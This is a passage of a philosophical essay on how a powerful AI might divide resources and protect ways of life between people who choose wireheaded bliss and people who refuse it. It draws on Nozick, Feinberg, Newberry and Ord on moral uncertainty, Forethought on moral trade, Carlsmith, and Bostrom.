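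She might feel pressure even if nobody tried to persuade her. Suppose 90 of the town's 100 residents connect. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better argument than telling someone who already has friends and roots in a place to leave. He suggests that people joining a community could sign a contract that compensates them if it later changes. Such a contract would not help her much, because the town has changed no rules. Each neighbour has only decided what to do with his own brain, and on Nozick's view she has no right to their help in preserving her way of life. This is harsh, but a choir can't force its members to stay either. The AI could at least find the other nine refusers, and more in nearby towns, and help them live close together.

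Similarly, the beekeeper can't veto her sister's choice, but the AI could tell the sister how much the beekeeper would miss her and ask how often she wants to come out and visit.

### A right to leave that nobody wants to use

The framework is supposed to improve over time as people try out different communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones, a process Nozick calls a filter. Suppose a tenth of the beekeeper's village moves away each year, while nobody leaves the village of bliss. The village of bliss would count as the better place by this test, even though its residents might stay only because they crave the pleasure, just as heavy demand for an implant might reflect only craving.

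Nozick noticed a version of this problem. He introduces the framework with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine. You could cheat by imagining people who want above all to live in your world, even as "abject slaves". They would never leave, so you would never have to treat them better. Nozick forbids this, as well as giving people a past that you know will make them want to stay.

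Permanent bliss might have the same effect on its users. But Nozick's ban applies only to the imaginary worlds, and in the real one he would let people bind themselves permanently. He says that if everybody did so, the voluntary framework would not operate again until the next generation came of age. If everybody were in permanent bliss and had no children, it would never operate again.

A right can benefit people who never use it. Most people never emigrate, but their government may treat them better because they could. This works only if some people are at least slightly inclined to leave. The right to leave would help the boatbuilder if the device failed and he started to suffer, but while the device works, the right does almost nothing for him, however badly the rest of his life is going. The AI would have to replace it with other protections, such as bringing him out on agreed dates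 and letting outsiders inspect his care.

Nozick would object to some of this, because he rules out compulsory information and waiting periods for people who want to join a new community. But the AI could still decline to supply a device without a trial. The beekeeper benefits much more from the right to leave, which she would use if her village ever made the device compulsory.

### Children in both villages

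Nozick does not claim to know what to do about children. He thinks someone must make sure they learn what other ways of life exist, but he expects some parents to object. A strict community might not want its children to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. The beekeeper's village might not want its children to hear about the device either.

*Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on a libertarian blog, argues against using legislation to make sure that communities educate their children. According to the post, communities have to trade to survive, so they will teach their children useful skills, and trade will bring in news of the outside world. Children who still got too little education could sue their parents when they grew up. Neither safeguard would work well here. A community fed by an AI doesn't need to trade, and a girl whose parents put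 her in permanent bliss at the age of six wouldn't mind what they had done, so she would never sue.

The AI therefore needs a rule that applies before the harm happens. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should keep important options available until the child can choose between them. Under this rule, neither village could permanently alter a child's reward system in a way that removed her ability to choose, and both would have to tell her the truth about the other. The village of bliss would find this harder, because somebody there would have to stay out of bliss to raise her.

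It is less clear what the AI should say to parents who want to raise a baby's usual mood slightly, as Pearce proposes. The child could still choose either village at eighteen, but she would choose with a temperament her parents had picked.

### Dividing the resources

Suppose ten people share 100 units of resources, and five of them want bliss. By the earlier figures, an ordinary life uses 10 units of resources and yields 0.5 units of pleasure from each, while a stimulated brain uses 1 unit and yields 50. The AI could stimulate everyone's brain and spend the remaining resources on new brains. Or it could give each group of five 50 units, and let the people who want bliss spend what they don't need on new brains. It could also serve only the original ten people and leave the remaining resources unused.

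| Plan | Pleasure of the five who refuse | Pleasure of the five who ask | Pleasure of new brains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to bliss | 250 | 250 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Equal split | 25 | 250 | 2,250 | 2,525 |
| The ten people only | 25 | 250 | 0 | 275 |

A hedonistic utilitarian objects to the equal split because it loses 2,475 units of pleasure, almost half of what the AI could have produced. The refusers' 50 units yield only 25 units of pleasure, when they could have yielded 2,500.

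But the ten people are hardly competing. The refusers need 50 units and the others need 5, so the AI can give all ten what they want and have 45 units left. Of the 2,475 units of lost pleasure, the refusers miss out on only 225, and the other 2,250 would have gone to 45 brains that don't exist yet.

Someone who thinks only existing people matter has no reason to regret those 2,250 units. A desire theorist can approve of the split because all ten people get what they asked for. Anyone who believes people have a right to a fair share will say the AI may not take the refusers' share, however much pleasure that share could produce.

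The conflict is much worse if resources are scarce. If the AI had only 30 units and gave the five people who want bliss everything they need, the refusers would get only half of what they need for an ordinary life.

### When the AI does not know which theory is right

The AI, like its builders, may be unsure whether hedonistic utilitarianism is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several ways to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The one with the most support in recent philosophy resembles an expected value calculation. For each option, the AI multiplies each theory's score by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results.

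Suppose the only rival to hedonistic utilitarianism is a theory of rights that scores the equal split at +100 and giving everything to bliss at −100. If p is the probability of hedonistic utilitarianism, the AI should give everything to bliss when

2,475p > 200(1 − p),

which is true if p is above about 7.5 per cent. If the AI controls 10,000 units of resources instead of 100, and the scores for rights stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.08 per cent.

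So a theory that the AI thinks is almost certainly false could decide what happens to the beekeeper, because the theory's stakes grow with the resources. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism. It could hurt the boatbuilder too, since an AI that gave a tiny probability to a religious view on which artificial pleasure is enormously bad might refuse him even a mild drug. The figure of 100 for rights is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to put different theories' scores on one scale.

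Newberry and Ord prefer an imaginary parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will then pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume they don't notice.

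Suppose 60 of 100 delegates are hedonistic utilitarians and 40 want an equal split. With 100 units of resources, the hedonists expect the lottery to yield

0.6 × 5,000 + 0.4 × 2,525 = 4,010

units of pleasure. They will reject any deal that yields less, so they will insist on at least 80 units for bliss. The remaining 20 would support only two of the five refusers.

If there were also 900 units of resources that nobody in the town was using, the hedonists would expect 40,100 units of pleasure from the lottery. They would get 47,525 by leaving 50 units of resources to the refusers and taking the other 950, so they should be glad to agree. The other delegates also have a reason to agree, because all five refusers would then be certain to be safe.

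A moral parliament therefore protects the beekeeper well when preserving her way of life requires giving up little compared with everything else at stake. When resources are scarce or the bargaining fails, 60 delegates can still outvote 40. The boatbuilder would probably do well in most parliaments, since delegates who disapproved of permanent bliss might accept yearly breaks from it instead of a ban.

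Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that considers each pair of options separately might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The delegates could avoid this by settling every issue together, but then nobody could work out what they would decide. An AI might manage this better than a person, though people would find its reasoning harder to check.

A simpler rule is to divide resources in proportion to how likely each theory is. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss this rule for charitable giving in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, and say philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. It might be a sensible way to divide the 45 spare units, but it would be a bad way to divide the resources people live on, because an AI that was 90 per cent sure of hedonistic utilitarianism would leave enough for only one refuser.

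### Trade between people who value different things

People could also bargain with each other directly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that groups with different moral views could gain enormously from trade. In one example, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, get all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. The beekeeper would do very well from this trade, because she wants healthy bees and good company and has no use for other galaxies.

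Small trades could also help. If the boatbuilder has 10 units and needs only 1, he could pay the beekeeper to visit him every month and check that the AI is looking after him.

Forethought also describes "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views with the same resources. If hedonists care only about bliss and other people care mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. This would suit someone who wanted Pearce's permanently raised mood, but not a beekeeper who wants no artificial pleasure. Hybrid goods may also become harder to arrange as technology improves. Hedonists and desire theorists both want people to be healthy today, but a life designed only for pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy.

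Trade achieves less when people want unlimited amounts of the same thing. Someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 will never have enough. Even two hedonists might compete for every galaxy if they disagreed about which experience was the most pleasant.

People like this could outbid the beekeeper for energy and land, since they can get a hundred times as much pleasure from each unit. Trade protects her only if she starts with enough to live on and nobody can take it from her.

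Threats could also make things worse for everyone. In Forethought's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care gives in. A hedonistic utilitarian would be especially vulnerable to such threats, because he cares about suffering wherever it occurs. An AI that enforced contracts would also have to prevent these threats. It could not leave everything to majority votes, because a majority might ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. In a town with few bliss users, the boatbuilder would be at risk of such a ban.

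### Respecting boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that some of his friends would endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss or of life in experience machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to think such a future would be worth almost nothing. If either side had complete control of the universe, it might destroy nearly everything the other values.

Carlsmith points out that people have lived with differences like these partly because nobody had enough power to force their values on everyone else. A single AI in charge of everything would remove this protection, even if its values were better than most people's.

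In his next essay, *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues for respecting boundaries between people or other agents whose values differ. "Clippy" is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which treats everyone else as raw material. We can be nicer than Clippy by leaving others in control of their own bodies and property, even if we see little value in what they do with them.

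This protects the beekeeper better than a parliament or a market would, because the protection doesn't weaken as the possible gains grow. The AI may not enter her brain or take her 10 units of resources, whether it could make 500 units of pleasure with them or 5 million. The boatbuilder is protected in the same way from villagers who want to unplug him for his own good.

But boundaries only keep other people out. They don't entitle the boatbuilder to a device or determine who should get the 45 spare units and the empty galaxies. The AI could exclude people's bodies, and enough resources for each of them to live on, from the bargaining, and use a parliament or trade to divide the rest. Since nobody would be strong enough to make the AI keep to this arrangement, its builders would do better to split its powers between several systems that can check each other.

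### If nobody needs the beekeeper

Even an AI that respected every boundary could change the beekeeper's life completely. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology could do every practical task better than they could. Work and leisure would both lose much of their point. For example, someone who goes running to stay healthy could take a pill instead. The AI could protect the bees from mites and make better honey than the beekeeper does.

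Bostrom takes engineered pleasure seriously as part of a good life in such a world, but he thinks a good life could include much more. People could have rich experiences of beauty and understanding, do things for their own sake, and keep up traditions. The boatbuilder could have all of these as well as a permanently raised mood, which seems better than permanent bliss alone. Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Technology could abolish the feeling, so the boatbuilder might spend thirty years in bliss without feeling bored and still have a life in which nothing interesting happened.

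For the beekeeper, the most useful suggestion is that people could give each other purposes. If her sister wants honey that the beekeeper made without help, no machine can supply it. Grandmothers already do something similar when they knit jumpers for children whose parents could buy better ones. To allow this, the AI would have to do less than it could. She might ask it to let her deal with the mites herself and to give advice only when she wants it, and it would then have to let her lose a colony now and then.
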